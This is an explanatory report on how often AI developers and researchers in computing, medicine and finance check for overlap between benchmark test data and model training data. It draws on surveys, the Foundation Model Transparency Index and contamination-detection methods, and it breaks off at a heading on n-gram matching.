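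The drawback of private tests is that readers must trust one organisation's judgement that the test is sound, unless a trustworthy third party can inspect it. Zhang and colleagues also expect public tests to remain the industry standard, so scores on them would still be hard to interpret.

A developer may have access to a private test, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems back for independent testing and relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the rest for training.

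New tests only work for a while, because developers keep releasing models trained on more recent text. Designers can add new questions regularly, but this costs money and makes results harder to compare over time. A new test may also draw on old material, such as Wikipedia articles that were already in the training data.

Test designers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove them before training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test. However, many tests have no canary string, and people who copy the questions elsewhere often leave it out. The original sources of the questions don't contain it either. The string can also cause a false alarm, since a web page can mention it without including any questions.

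Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of black-box test. In one, researchers give the model a benchmark's name and the beginning of an item, then check whether it completes the item. In another, they examine the probabilities that the model gives to the least expected words in a text, which should be higher if the text was in the training data. In the third, they check whether the model gives the benchmark's items a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. Some of these tests work only if the items appeared in the training data many times, or if the developer used particular training methods. A developer could also train its model not to reveal what it has memorised.

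Zhang and colleagues would use these methods to check the figures that developers report. For example, a much higher score on a public test than on a comparable private one would cast doubt on a report of little overlap. Such checks matter because Zhang and colleagues object that private tests require readers to trust a single organisation, and their own proposal does too when a developer keeps its data closed and publishes only statistics. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result.

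### The 2025 Transparency Index

A stricter and more recent assessment found no developer that reported overlap adequately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. None earned the indicator for overlap, which was added that year. All but Midjourney, which makes image generators, had published evaluations of their models' capabilities. Three of the researchers behind the Index also worked on the 2024 count.

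To earn the point, a company had to report overlap for every capability evaluation it gave results for and describe its general method. The scoring guide gives an invented example of a sufficient answer, with a percentage for each of four benchmarks and a link to the procedure. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average total by almost ten points, but no company gained the point for overlap.

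The fall from nine of 30 to none of 13 exaggerates the change, because the assessments covered different developers and applied different rules. The four developers that passed in 2024 with public training data are not in the Index, which excludes non-profit developers. Apple declined to take part. Of the twelve companies in both assessments, four passed in 2024 (OpenAI, Meta, Writer and Alibaba) and none passed in the Index.

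The stricter rule explains part of that fall. OpenAI covered six out of eight benchmarks for GPT-4 and Alibaba covered eight out of 14 for Qwen2, so neither would have met it. But OpenAI also disclosed less than before. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the Index's record of the company's answers, lists o3's results on MMLU and a version of SWE-bench but marks overlap as "Not disclosed".

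IBM earned 95 of the 100 points, the highest total in the Index's history, but not the point for overlap. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM told the Index team that it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models. It had still reported scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and other public benchmarks. IBM said a forthcoming report on Granite 4 would include overlap figures. IBM disclosed its energy use and the cost of building its models, so a general preference for secrecy does not explain the missing overlap figures.

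Most of the companies in the Index also disclosed too little for outsiders to measure overlap themselves. Eight of the 13 earned none of the five points for basic properties of their training data. Those points cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether a third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% the previous year to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For six of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Index team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. The team could have missed a disclosure, although those companies had a chance to correct their scores.

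The Index's website lists the December 2025 edition as current. Wan and colleagues published that edition in a journal in 2026, so a 2026 citation does not refer to a newer assessment. The assessment covers models including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and its result does not show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about the models that have replaced them.

### A spot check of recent model reports

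Some developers report checks for overlap in their latest technical reports, as of December 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the share of test questions with matches, *K2-Horizon* gives the number of documents removed, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its rule for removing documents. The training data for *Olmo 3* is public. These examples are a spot check of developers that describe their training data in unusual detail, so they can't be used to estimate how common such reporting is.

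*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a total overlap of 6.0% across all 30 benchmarks, whereas NVIDIA had published no overlap analysis for the model that Zhang and colleagues assessed in 2024. However, readers need the figure for each benchmark to interpret its score. The total also covers only post-training data, which leaves out most of the text a model is trained on.

*K2-Horizon* comes closer to the Index's standard in one respect, because its developers removed matches for every benchmark they report results on. The number of documents removed does not show how many test items were affected, since a single popular question can appear in thousands of documents. Outsiders could count the affected items, because the training data is public.

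Few prominent developers release their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It does mention a Swiss public consortium that released its training data along with its model and code.

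## How often do computing papers address overlap?

Most researchers who publish on language models test models that someone else built. The most detailed evidence on how they deal with overlap comes from a survey by Williams and colleagues of papers at ICSE, the software engineering conference. In that survey, 58 of 177 papers (32.8%) acknowledged overlap as a threat to validity. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent count for computing as a whole.

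### The ICSE survey

Williams and colleagues started with all 692 research-track papers from 2023 to 2025. A search for keywords such as "LLM", "transformer" and "agent" left 304 candidates. The researchers screened these by title, then abstract, then full text, and kept 174 that reported an experiment with at least one language model, even if only as a baseline. They also read 80 of the 388 papers that the keywords had not matched and added the three that qualified, which brought the total to 177.

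Three in 80 suggests that about a dozen relevant papers are still missing, although three is a small number to extrapolate from. Adding a dozen papers, for a total of 189, would make little difference to the share that mention overlap. It would be 31% if none of the missing papers mentioned it and 37% if all of them did.

The team held two pilot rounds in which everyone coded four papers and then discussed the results. Each member then extracted information from a share of the papers. The paper gives no measure of how well the members agreed.

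| ICSE | Papers | Discuss overlap as a threat | Use only open models | Use at least one commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 6 (18.8%) | 22 (68.8%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| 2024 | 55 | 14 (25.5%) | 25 (45.5%) | 30 (54.5%) |
| 2025 | 90 | 38 (42.2%) | 24 (26.7%) | 66 (73.3%) |
| Total | 177 | 58 (32.8%) | 71 (40.1%) | 106 (59.9%) |

The share of papers that discuss overlap more than doubled in two years. The number of papers that do not discuss it also doubled, from 26 to 52, because the conference published almost three times as many papers with language model experiments in 2025 as in 2023.

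The share may have risen because software engineers became more aware of the problem, or because they changed models. In 2023 the most popular model was CodeBERT, an open model for code, which appeared in 11 of the 32 papers. By 2025 it appeared in 12 of 90, while GPT-4 appeared in 45 and GPT-3.5 in 39. A researcher who tests GPT-4 on public programming problems has a more obvious reason to worry about overlap than one who trains a small model on data they chose themselves.

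Williams and colleagues do not publish the figures that would separate these two explanations. In the extreme case, if every paper discussing overlap had used a commercial model, the rate among papers with commercial models would have been 60% in 2023 (6 of 10), 47% in 2024 (14 of 30) and 58% in 2025 (38 of 66). The whole increase would then come from the switch to commercial models, and researchers who used them would have been no more likely to mention overlap in 2025 than in 2023. Both explanations probably account for part of the increase.

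Nobody has yet counted how many ICSE 2026 papers mention overlap. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, extends the sample to that year but examines countries, institutions and types of model instead. It also covers ICSE's track for industrial practice, which the earlier survey left out. Of the 84 papers using language models in that track from 2023 to 2026, 40.5% used only commercial models, compared with 21.2% in the research track. Overlap is therefore likely to be harder to check in the industrial papers, and nobody has counted how many of them mention it.

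### What the 58 papers had done

The 32.8% is the share of papers that acknowledged overlap as a threat. It includes papers that took no precautions and excludes any that took precautions without describing overlap as a threat, so the share that avoided overlap or screened for it could be higher or lower.

In the survey of 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024, at least 14% discussed leakage. Among ICSE papers from the same two years, 20 of 87 (23%) did, but the two surveys used different rules for recording a discussion, which could explain the difference.

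The three ICSE papers about contamination or memorisation, two from 2024 and one from 2025, are *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* and *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. Memorisation is broader than overlap with test data, since a model can also memorise passwords or licensed code that no benchmark contains.

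Williams and colleagues also list the precautions they found, though without counting how many papers took each one.

| Precaution | What the researchers did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal filtering | Used test items created after the model's training cutoff | Avoids overlap |
| Obfuscation or perturbation | Altered the code or wording of test items but kept what the program does | Avoids exact overlap |
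| Cleaning, splitting and deduplication | Removed items shared by the training, validation and test sets | Screens the data the researchers hold |
| Cross-dataset evaluation | Tested on both classic and recent benchmarks | Avoids overlap in part, and may reveal it |
| Ablation study | Removed part of a technique to see whether the score fell | Neither |
| Complex or zero-shot prompting | Asked for elaborate reasoning, or gave the model no worked examples | Neither |

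Temporal filtering is a common choice. Some researchers did it by using datasets that others had built to minimise overlap, such as GitBug-Java and ClassEval. Anyone who reuses such a dataset with a later model needs to compare the dates again.

Researchers who train or fine-tune a model themselves can clean and deduplicate their data by comparing the training set with the test set and removing whatever appears in both. One method is clone detection, which finds identical or nearly identical code. These checks do not show what was in the much larger body of text that the original developer used for pretraining.

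Ablation studies test whether part of a tool improves its results, rather than whether the test data overlaps with the training data. For example, a program-repair tool built around a commercial model might fix 60 of 100 known faults, but only 45 when researchers switch off its search component. The drop is good evidence that the component helps, but it does not show how many of the other 45 repairs the model reproduced from its training data. The component may also have helped by giving the model enough context to reproduce a published repair. Williams and colleagues count ablation as a way to mitigate overlap, but it is better evidence that a technique helps than that a score is unaffected by overlap.

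Zero-shot prompting offers even less protection, because removing worked examples from the instructions doesn't change what the model has memorized from its training data. Williams and colleagues say only that zero-shot prompting helps reduce the likelihood that a model succeeds by exact recall, and they caution that no strategy can entirely remove the risk when the training data is unavailable.

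The survey's list includes no search of a pretraining corpus and no black-box test, though individual papers may have done either, since the list is a summary with examples. Few of the researchers could have searched the training data of every model they used, which is the most direct kind of check. By 2025 only 24 of the 90 papers relied entirely on open models, so at most 27% could have included a complete search, compared with 69% in 2023. The true maximum must be lower, because "open" in this survey generally means that the developer released the parameters, not necessarily the training data. Acknowledgement of overlap became more common over the same period.

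### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Researchers who design a benchmark have more control over overlap than those who use one, because they choose the test items. The largest survey of how they use that control, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025), covered 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 79.8% did not consider or handle overlap.

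Two annotators read each paper independently and recorded a check for overlap only if the paper explicitly examined or mitigated overlap. They looked for terms such as "leakage", "cutoff date" and "time-based split", and recorded the sentences that supported each positive label. If they still disagreed after looking again, two more people joined the discussion. Agreement was high, with κ between 0.76 and 0.92 across the attributes they coded. Requiring a paper to examine or mitigate overlap is stricter than the rule for ICSE, because a passing acknowledgement should not be enough. The annotators may sometimes have accepted an acknowledgement anyway, since it would contain the terms they were looking for.

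The rate for the whole period gives a poor picture of current practice. Eighty-seven of the benchmarks were never tested on language models at all, and the early ones date from years when few people had reason to think about pretraining data. The yearly counts are more informative:

- In 2024, 165 of 210 new benchmarks ignored overlap, so 45 (21%) addressed it.
- In 2025, 236 of 316 ignored it, so 80 (25%) addressed it.

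The number of new benchmarks that ignored overlap rose by 43% from 2024 to 2025, although Cao and colleagues write that it "nearly doubled". The total number of new benchmarks rose by 50%, so the share that ignored overlap fell slightly. Their broader point still holds, because 71 more benchmarks ignored overlap in 2025 than in 2024. If the overall rate applies to all 672 benchmarks, only about 11 of the 146 released before 2024 addressed overlap.

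*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a different version of the survey's figures, in which 82.5% of 572 benchmarks did not address overlap. These figures probably come from an earlier draft, and the later text still gives the total as 572 in a few places. The survey also reports that 67.1% of benchmarks did not deduplicate, or did not mention doing so, but this figure concerns repeated items within a benchmark, not whether anyone compared the benchmark with a model's training data.

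The 2025 rate of 42% for ICSE papers is the share that discuss the threat of contamination, while the 25% for code benchmarks is the share whose designers did something about it. An ICSE paper with one sentence about possible contamination counts in the first rate and should not count in the second, so the two rates do not show that benchmark designers are more careless.

### A review of 445 benchmarks with no count

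*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the most comprehensive review of benchmarks outside programming, examines whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure, but does not include a count of papers that address overlap. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Filtering by keyword left 2,189, screening with a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those.

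The review recommends that benchmark designers test for contamination, keep some items private for later use, and investigate whether their source material was already in common training corpora. But the codebook, which lists every question the reviewers answered about each paper, has no question about any of these precautions. The closest one is about which data splits a benchmark provides, and a public test split is not the same as a set of private items. We therefore can't calculate from the published results how often studies check for overlap.

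Bean and colleagues did record where test items came from, which is relevant to the risk of overlap. They found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones, and 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2%, and designers wrote new items by hand for 43.3%. Most benchmarks drew on more than one source, so a benchmark can count in several of these categories.

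Because benchmarks can reuse questions from older sources, the date of a benchmark's paper doesn't reliably show whether its questions are newer than a model's training cutoff. Checking this requires finding out when each source was published. Cao and colleagues found at least 15 programming benchmarks that build on a single earlier one, HumanEval.

A benchmark that reuses old questions may still avoid overlap with training data if its designers rewrite them thoroughly. The benchmarks outside the 42.6% were not necessarily safe either, since even handwritten questions go online when designers release a benchmark.

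### Exposure through ChatGPT in 2023

Balloccu and colleagues reviewed how test data was exposed through ChatGPT, not how often papers check for overlap. They searched five databases and the proceedings of major conferences for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The search was not limited to computer science. They found 255 papers and judged 212 relevant, of which only 70 had been peer-reviewed at the time.

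In 90 of the 212 papers (42%), researchers used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what they entered. Many did so before OpenAI released a programming interface for ChatGPT on 1 March 2023. Use of the website fell quickly afterwards but continued until September. Some researchers said they chose it because it was free, and others may not have known about the policy.

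To build their estimate, the reviewers recorded which datasets each team had entered, which part of each, and how many items. Seven papers did not say how many items, so the reviewers wrote to their authors, two of whom did not reply. When several papers used the same dataset, the reviewers counted only the largest exposure. This affected 18 datasets, and adding the exposures together instead gave almost the same total.

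The total was 4,714,753 items from 263 datasets. About 93.8% came from datasets that the reviewers had to treat as a whole, either because they had no separate test portion or because the paper did not identify the portion used. Only 5.6%, or about 264,000 items, came from portions identified as test data or as development data, which researchers use to tune a method before the final test. The total is a reasonable estimate of how much benchmark material researchers exposed, but not of how many test questions they exposed.

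The reviewers classed 142 datasets as highly exposed, meaning researchers had entered more than 95% of the dataset or of the portion they used. For another 66, the share was less than 5%. Several teams also entered the correct answers, either as worked examples or because they used ChatGPT to grade other systems' output. Balloccu and colleagues consider this the worst kind of exposure, since a developer could train on the questions and answers together.

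The 42% is a rate of leaking, regardless of whether a team considered overlap. A team that used the programming interface would count as having leaked nothing even if it never thought about overlap, while a team that wrote new questions to avoid overlap, and explained why, would count as having leaked if it then typed them into the website. The second team's own results would probably be sound, because the model could not have trained on the questions before the team entered them. The leak would instead affect later researchers who used the same questions to test a later model.

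Researchers had written some of the exposed datasets for a single study and never released them, which potentially left OpenAI as the only other organisation with a copy. Outsiders could not check a later model for overlap with such a dataset because they would not have its text.

The review also found that only 62 of the 212 papers (29%) gave the model version or said when the experiments ran. Without this information, readers can't tell which training cutoff applied, or whether the test items were older or newer than the training data.

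### Why there is no field-wide count

Nobody appears to have searched a large archive, such as arXiv or the ACL Anthology (the main archive of language-processing research), to count how many papers check for overlap with pretraining data. Sainz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a growing number of papers mention contamination, but supported this with six examples, most of them reports on new models.

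Scale is no longer an obstacle to such a project. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched an open catalogue of research for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They collected 112,303 records and used an automated classifier to select 18,574 that evaluate models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They studied how far the tested models lag behind the best ones available, and none of their six hypotheses concerns overlap. One relevant finding is that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the evaluation took place. The reporting gap that Balloccu and colleagues noticed in 2023 therefore appears to be common across a much larger body of work.

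A harder problem is deciding what to count. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types, according to what reaches the model:

- the test item itself, in any form, including a paraphrase or translation
- the source material from which someone wrote the item
- the outcome that an item asks the model to predict
- the general pattern of the items, so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning
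- the answer, found by the model during the test, for example by searching the web

Only the first type is overlap in the sense of test items or close equivalents appearing in the training data. A paper may address one type and ignore the others. For instance, keeping a test private prevents the first type but not the second if the questions come from published case reports.

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders look for disclosures in 41 documents, 20 of which were evaluation papers. None of the 41 addressed all five types, but the coders disagreed so often that the individual rates are hard to rely on. On the 29 documents in the main round, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, depending on the question. When one coder repeated the work, κ between the two attempts was 0.84, so one person could apply the instructions consistently, but the two coders understood them differently. They disagreed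 mainly about when a question applied to a document, and less about what the document said. Text-mining would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide when each question applies.

A program would also struggle to measure a rare practice. The rate it reported would combine correct detections with false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

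Sensitivity is the share of papers with a check that the program detects, and specificity is the share of papers without one that it correctly rejects. If 2% of 18,574 papers had searched pretraining data for test items, and the program had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would correctly flag about 334 papers and wrongly flag about 910, for a reported rate of 6.7%. The program could easily flag papers wrongly, because many use the word "decontamination" to describe what a model's developer did or should have done.

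Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the program makes them. Gringras and Salahshoor did this when they estimated that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Correction works well for a practice that common, but for a rare one, a small mistake about the program's accuracy matters much more. In the example above, someone who believed the specificity was 96% instead of 95% would correct the 6.7% to about 3.1%, which is about one and a half times the true rate. To get a reliable figure, a team would probably need people to read every paper the program flagged and a large random sample of the rest.

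## How often do medical and financial papers address overlap?

In medicine, *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) found that 21 of 159 studies in leading journals (13.2%) clearly reported whether their test data were independent. In finance, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.8% of 164 conference papers acknowledged look-ahead bias, a related problem in which a model is tested on past events but its training data include what happened next. Neither figure shows how many papers searched for overlap. Several other medical reviews discuss overlap but don't count how many studies address it.

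### The checklist item on independent test data

Ko and colleagues compared each study with MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist of what researchers should report when they measure a model's accuracy on a medical task. Park, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, set out its six items. The last is whether the test data were independent, and it has two parts:

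- whether any of the test data went into training the model, or into testing and improving the prompts (the instructions given to the model)
- the exact web addresses of any test data from the internet

The first part combines overlap with the training data and a different problem, in which researchers adjust a prompt until the model does well on certain cases, then report its score on those same cases. Researchers know which cases they used to write their prompts, but they usually don't know what was in a commercial model's training data.

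Ko and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work published between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 25 June 2024. They kept only original research from the top 10% of journals by impact factor in each of 59 clinical specialties. This left 159 studies out of 13,515 records. Two reviewers extracted the information independently, and their agreement across the whole checklist was κ = 0.69. Ko and colleagues give no separate figure for the item on test data.

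A study met the first part of the item if it clearly reported whether any test data had gone into training or prompt development. Ko and colleagues don't say how many of the 21 studies addressed training data and how many addressed only prompts, and they don't separate statements backed by evidence from those that weren't. Under this wording, a study that disclosed overlap would count, but one that said only that overlap was possible probably would not. The share of studies that addressed overlap with training data in some way could therefore be higher or lower than 13.2%.

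All 159 studies were published before the checklist came out in September 2024, so the low rate shows what researchers reported voluntarily.

Overlap is a more obvious concern for the 76 studies that took test data from the internet. Ko and colleagues don't say how many of the 21 were in this group, but even if all of them were, the rate would be only 28%. When a study doesn't address overlap, readers can still judge the risk by checking whether the questions were online before the training data ended, but they need the web addresses of the data and the model's training cutoff. Of the 76 studies, 43 (56.6%) gave the addresses, and 86 of all 159 (54.1%) gave the cutoff.

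One of the 18 radiology studies (5.6%) met the item, compared with 20 of the 141 others (14.2%). With so few radiology studies, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the radiology rate is about 1% to 26%.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) ask more directly about overlap in a revised checklist with the same title. They want authors to disclose any overlap between the test data and the data used to train or adapt the model. For test data from the internet, they also want authors to address whether the model may have been trained on it. A survey that recorded this last point separately would give a much clearer count than the 13.2%, but nobody appears to have done one yet.

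### Radiology studies before and after a new checklist

A larger review of radiology research does not count the studies that address overlap. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 studies published between 30 November 2022 and 31 December 2024. They write in the introduction that researchers should consider whether test data might have been in a model's training data, but their main results table has no item for this. The table does show the sources of the test data: 99 studies (40.2%) used public data, 102 (41.5%) used hospital data and 44 (17.9%) used data generated for testing. A few studies used more than one source.

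Suh and colleagues counted the studies that rephrased public cases, which is one way to avoid overlap. Of the 109 studies that tested models on radiology cases (images or descriptions of what the images show), 71 (65.1%) used public cases, and none of these rephrased them. Some may have avoided overlap in another way, such as by choosing cases that appeared after the model's training cutoff, but the review has no data on this.

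The review also compares studies published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM, a broader checklist for medical research with language models, appeared online. The rows below show the items most relevant to judging overlap, plus the only item that changed significantly.

| What the study used or reported | Before 25 July 2024 (124 studies) | From 25 July 2024 (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
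| Public test data | 49 (39.5%) | 50 (41.0%) |
| Hospital test data | 47 (37.9%) | 55 (45.1%) |
| Exact model version | 33 (26.6%) | 35 (28.7%) |
| Date the researchers used the model | 46 (37.1%) | 42 (34.4%) |
| Full prompts | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |

Papers reported full prompts less often after the checklist appeared. No other difference was statistically significant once Suh and colleagues corrected for 27 comparisons.

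The comparison is weak evidence of whether the checklist works, because the second period lasts only about five months. Journals often take longer than that to review and publish a paper, so many authors in the second group had probably submitted their work before they could have read the checklist. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also did not record whether studies addressed overlap, so even a longer comparison could not have detected a change in that practice.

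The share of studies that report a model's version can depend heavily on how "version" is defined. Ko and colleagues found that 96.9% of their studies gave the model's version, including all 18 in radiology, whereas Suh and colleagues found that only 27.6% gave the exact version. The stricter definition is more useful for judging overlap because one product name can cover several versions, which may have different training data. The 2025 checklist gives the example of "gpt-4o", which could refer to any of three dated versions.

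### Medical licensing examinations

Researchers often test models on medical examinations, and many of the questions are online. In *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that tested models on Chinese medical examinations. They rated each study with their own 12-item checklist. Their article describes items on the source and year of the exam, the number of questions, the availability of the data, the model version, the prompts and the statistical methods, but it mentions no item on overlap.

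They rated ten of the 14 studies as high quality, which required at least ten points out of 12, and the other four as moderate. A study could apparently get a high rating without considering whether the exam was in the model's training data. Zong and colleagues write in their discussion that they can't rule out an effect of contamination on the scores.

Four of the 14 studies in the review omitted the year of the exam, and six did not report when the model was tested. Readers need both dates to judge the risk of overlap. The exams range from 2017 to 2024, and a score on the 2017 exam is much more likely to reflect memorised answers than a score on an exam held after the model's training cutoff.

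*Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* lists possible overlap with training data as an important limitation. The researchers also put each question in a new conversation "to prevent cross-contamination", which stops earlier questions from influencing later answers but does not change what the model learned in training.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* builds a benchmark from public medical questions and screens it for overlap by measuring contamination in several models. The contamination ratios were 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B, and substantially lower for three other models. The paper then repeats the analysis on 200 questions judged uncontaminated.

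### Studies of literature screening

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reviewed 29 papers that test whether models can do the first stage of a systematic review, which is to read titles and abstracts and decide which studies are relevant. Many of the 29 papers were from medicine, and six were from software engineering. The review mainly examined how researchers measure performance, but it also recorded some information about overlap.

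In these studies, each test item is an abstract paired with the reviewers' decision to include or exclude it. The abstract is often public and may well be in the training data, which does little harm by itself. The greater risk is that the training data also includes the finished systematic review, which normally lists the studies it included. The model could then reproduce the reviewers' decisions without judging the abstracts.

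Nine of the 29 papers avoided this risk by testing models on new reviews instead of repeating old ones, a design Madeyski and colleagues call prospective. The correct decisions in such a study don't exist until the reviewers make them, so they can't be in the training data of an existing model. Another paper repeated published reviews but used data that appeared after the model's release. These ten papers make up 34% of the sample. Researchers may have chosen a prospective design for other reasons, so this is not a count of teams that considered overlap.

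Only one of the eight papers that used public benchmarks mentioned overlap between training and test data, and it called for large, independent sets of new data. Another paper, from software engineering, acknowledged the risk but took no steps to reduce it. Three teams that had repeated older reviews suggested that others could use their data as benchmarks, which would make those reviews more likely to appear in future training data.

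These counts describe only the 29 papers in Madeyski and colleagues' sample, which they call a convenience sample and drew from two existing systematic reviews and their own informal searches. One person extracted all the data. The 34% is higher than Ko and colleagues' 13.2%, but it measures how researchers designed their studies, while the 13.2% measures what they reported.

### Look-ahead bias in finance

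Financial researchers often test a trading strategy with a backtest, which applies the strategy to past data to see how much money it would have made. Each simulated decision should depend only on information available at the time. Look-ahead bias occurs when later information influences a decision.

A researcher might give a model the business news from January 2020 and ask whether an airline's shares will rise or fall over the next three months. If the model's training data runs to 2024, it includes many articles about the pandemic and the collapse in air travel, so the model can correctly answer "fall" without any ability to forecast.

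Look-ahead bias can occur even when training and test data do not overlap. If the researcher has just written the question, a search of the training data would find no matching text, but the model may have learned the outcome from other documents. Angulo and colleagues classify this as a separate type of contamination from exposure to the test item itself.

To avoid look-ahead bias, a test must simulate decisions only on dates after the model's training cutoff. For earlier decisions, the model may have learned what happened next. Kong and colleagues point out that the stated cutoff is not always reliable, since some models have produced specific information about events after it.

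Look-ahead bias can also come from outside the training data, when a model searches for documents during the test and finds later information. Filtering the documents by date does not fully solve this problem, because publishers can edit a page without changing its original date, and search engines rank old pages partly by how much attention they received later. Kong and colleagues cite a case in which a search limited to documents from before 2020 returned material shaped by the events at the US Capitol in 2021.

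### The survey of 164 finance papers

Kong and colleagues collected 390 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance. They excluded 226 workshop papers from their analysis of bias, which left 164 from the main programmes of 11 conferences. Ten of the conferences cover machine learning, data mining, language processing or AI in general, and the other, ICAIF, specialises in AI for finance. The sample leaves out finance and economics journals, whose reviewers have known about look-ahead bias for much longer and may be stricter about it.

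Forty-four papers (26.8%) acknowledged look-ahead bias. None of the five biases in the survey came up in more than 28% of the papers, and only two papers (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or disappeared from the market.

Kong and colleagues sorted the papers by topic using keywords, and people then verified the results. They don't say how many people read each paper for biases or how often those readers agreed. They also don't define what counted as acknowledging a bias, so a single sentence about look-ahead bias may have counted. As with the ICSE survey, the rate doesn't show how many papers did anything about the problem.

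The rate probably looks worse than it is because the denominator includes papers that are not at risk of look-ahead bias. The bias is a danger when a model predicts something or makes a trade, but not when it extracts a figure from a company's annual report. In the full collection of 390 papers, only 55 (14%) fall under forecasting, portfolios or risk management, although some papers in other categories also use backtests. If half of the 164 conference papers tested models on past events, and all 44 acknowledgements came from that half, the rate among the papers at risk would be 54%. Kong and colleagues do not publish the figures needed to calculate the actual rate.

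They also surveyed people who work with language models in finance. Of the 50 who completed all the required questions, 35 (70%) considered look-ahead bias very or extremely critical. Only 11 (22%) said they always or often run technical checks for the five biases, while 21 (42%) said they rarely or never do. There was no separate question about checks for look-ahead bias. More than half of the 112 respondents did not finish the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

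### Why exposure differs by field

A missing statement about overlap is more worrying for some kinds of test data than for others.

| Test data | What the model may have learned in training | How researchers can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished hospital records | Usually nothing about these patients | Keep the records private |
| Public exam questions and quiz cases | The question and the answer, possibly from many copies | Write new questions or thoroughly rewrite old ones |
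| Past prices and events | The outcome, from news reports and later commentary | Test only on dates after the training cutoff |

Hospitals do not normally put patient records on the web, so developers have no ordinary way to collect them. A study that uses such records probably has no serious overlap problem, even if it does not mention overlap. Ko and colleagues' finding therefore does not mean that the scores in the other 87% of studies are doubtful.

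Hospital data seems to be unusually common in radiology, where Suh and colleagues found it in 41.5% of studies. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites Bedi and colleagues' review of 519 healthcare studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

Private data can also end up in a model's training data once researchers use it. In Ko and colleagues' sample, 55 studies used a public interface such as the ChatGPT website. Any cases the researchers entered there could have reached the training data of later models, as in the papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed.

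A model tested on public exams may have learned from both the questions and the correct answers during training. *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* explains that many old exam questions are online, but outsiders find it hard to check whether a model was trained on them because complete training data was not publicly available for any of the models it covers.

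Rewriting the questions can reduce overlap with a public exam, but it does not help with financial forecasts. The answer to a question about airline shares in early 2020 is the same however the question is phrased, and it appears in many documents. Kong and colleagues suggest replacing the company's name and checking whether the model still produces facts about the original company. This can reveal that a model is relying on memorized facts, but it does not remove what the model learned in training about the market as a whole.

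Markets produce new test data every trading day, but the period after a model's training cutoff is short. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 would have only about six months of clean data by December, and a strategy can do well for six months through luck. Some of the people Kong and colleagues surveyed wanted backtests of at least five years, but the model would probably be obsolete before that much clean data existed. An alternative is to train a model only on text from before the test period, and Kong and colleagues cite NoLBERT as an example.

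## How much does a reported check establish?

Surveys usually record whether someone checked for overlap, but not how good the check was. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, for example, a developer that removed only word-for-word copies of test items would count the same as one that also removed paraphrases and translations, although readers would have less reason to trust the first developer's test results.

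According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), n-gram matching is the most common check because it is simple and works on very large datasets. It looks for runs of n consecutive words or tokens that appear in both a test item and a training document.

### N-gram matching step by step

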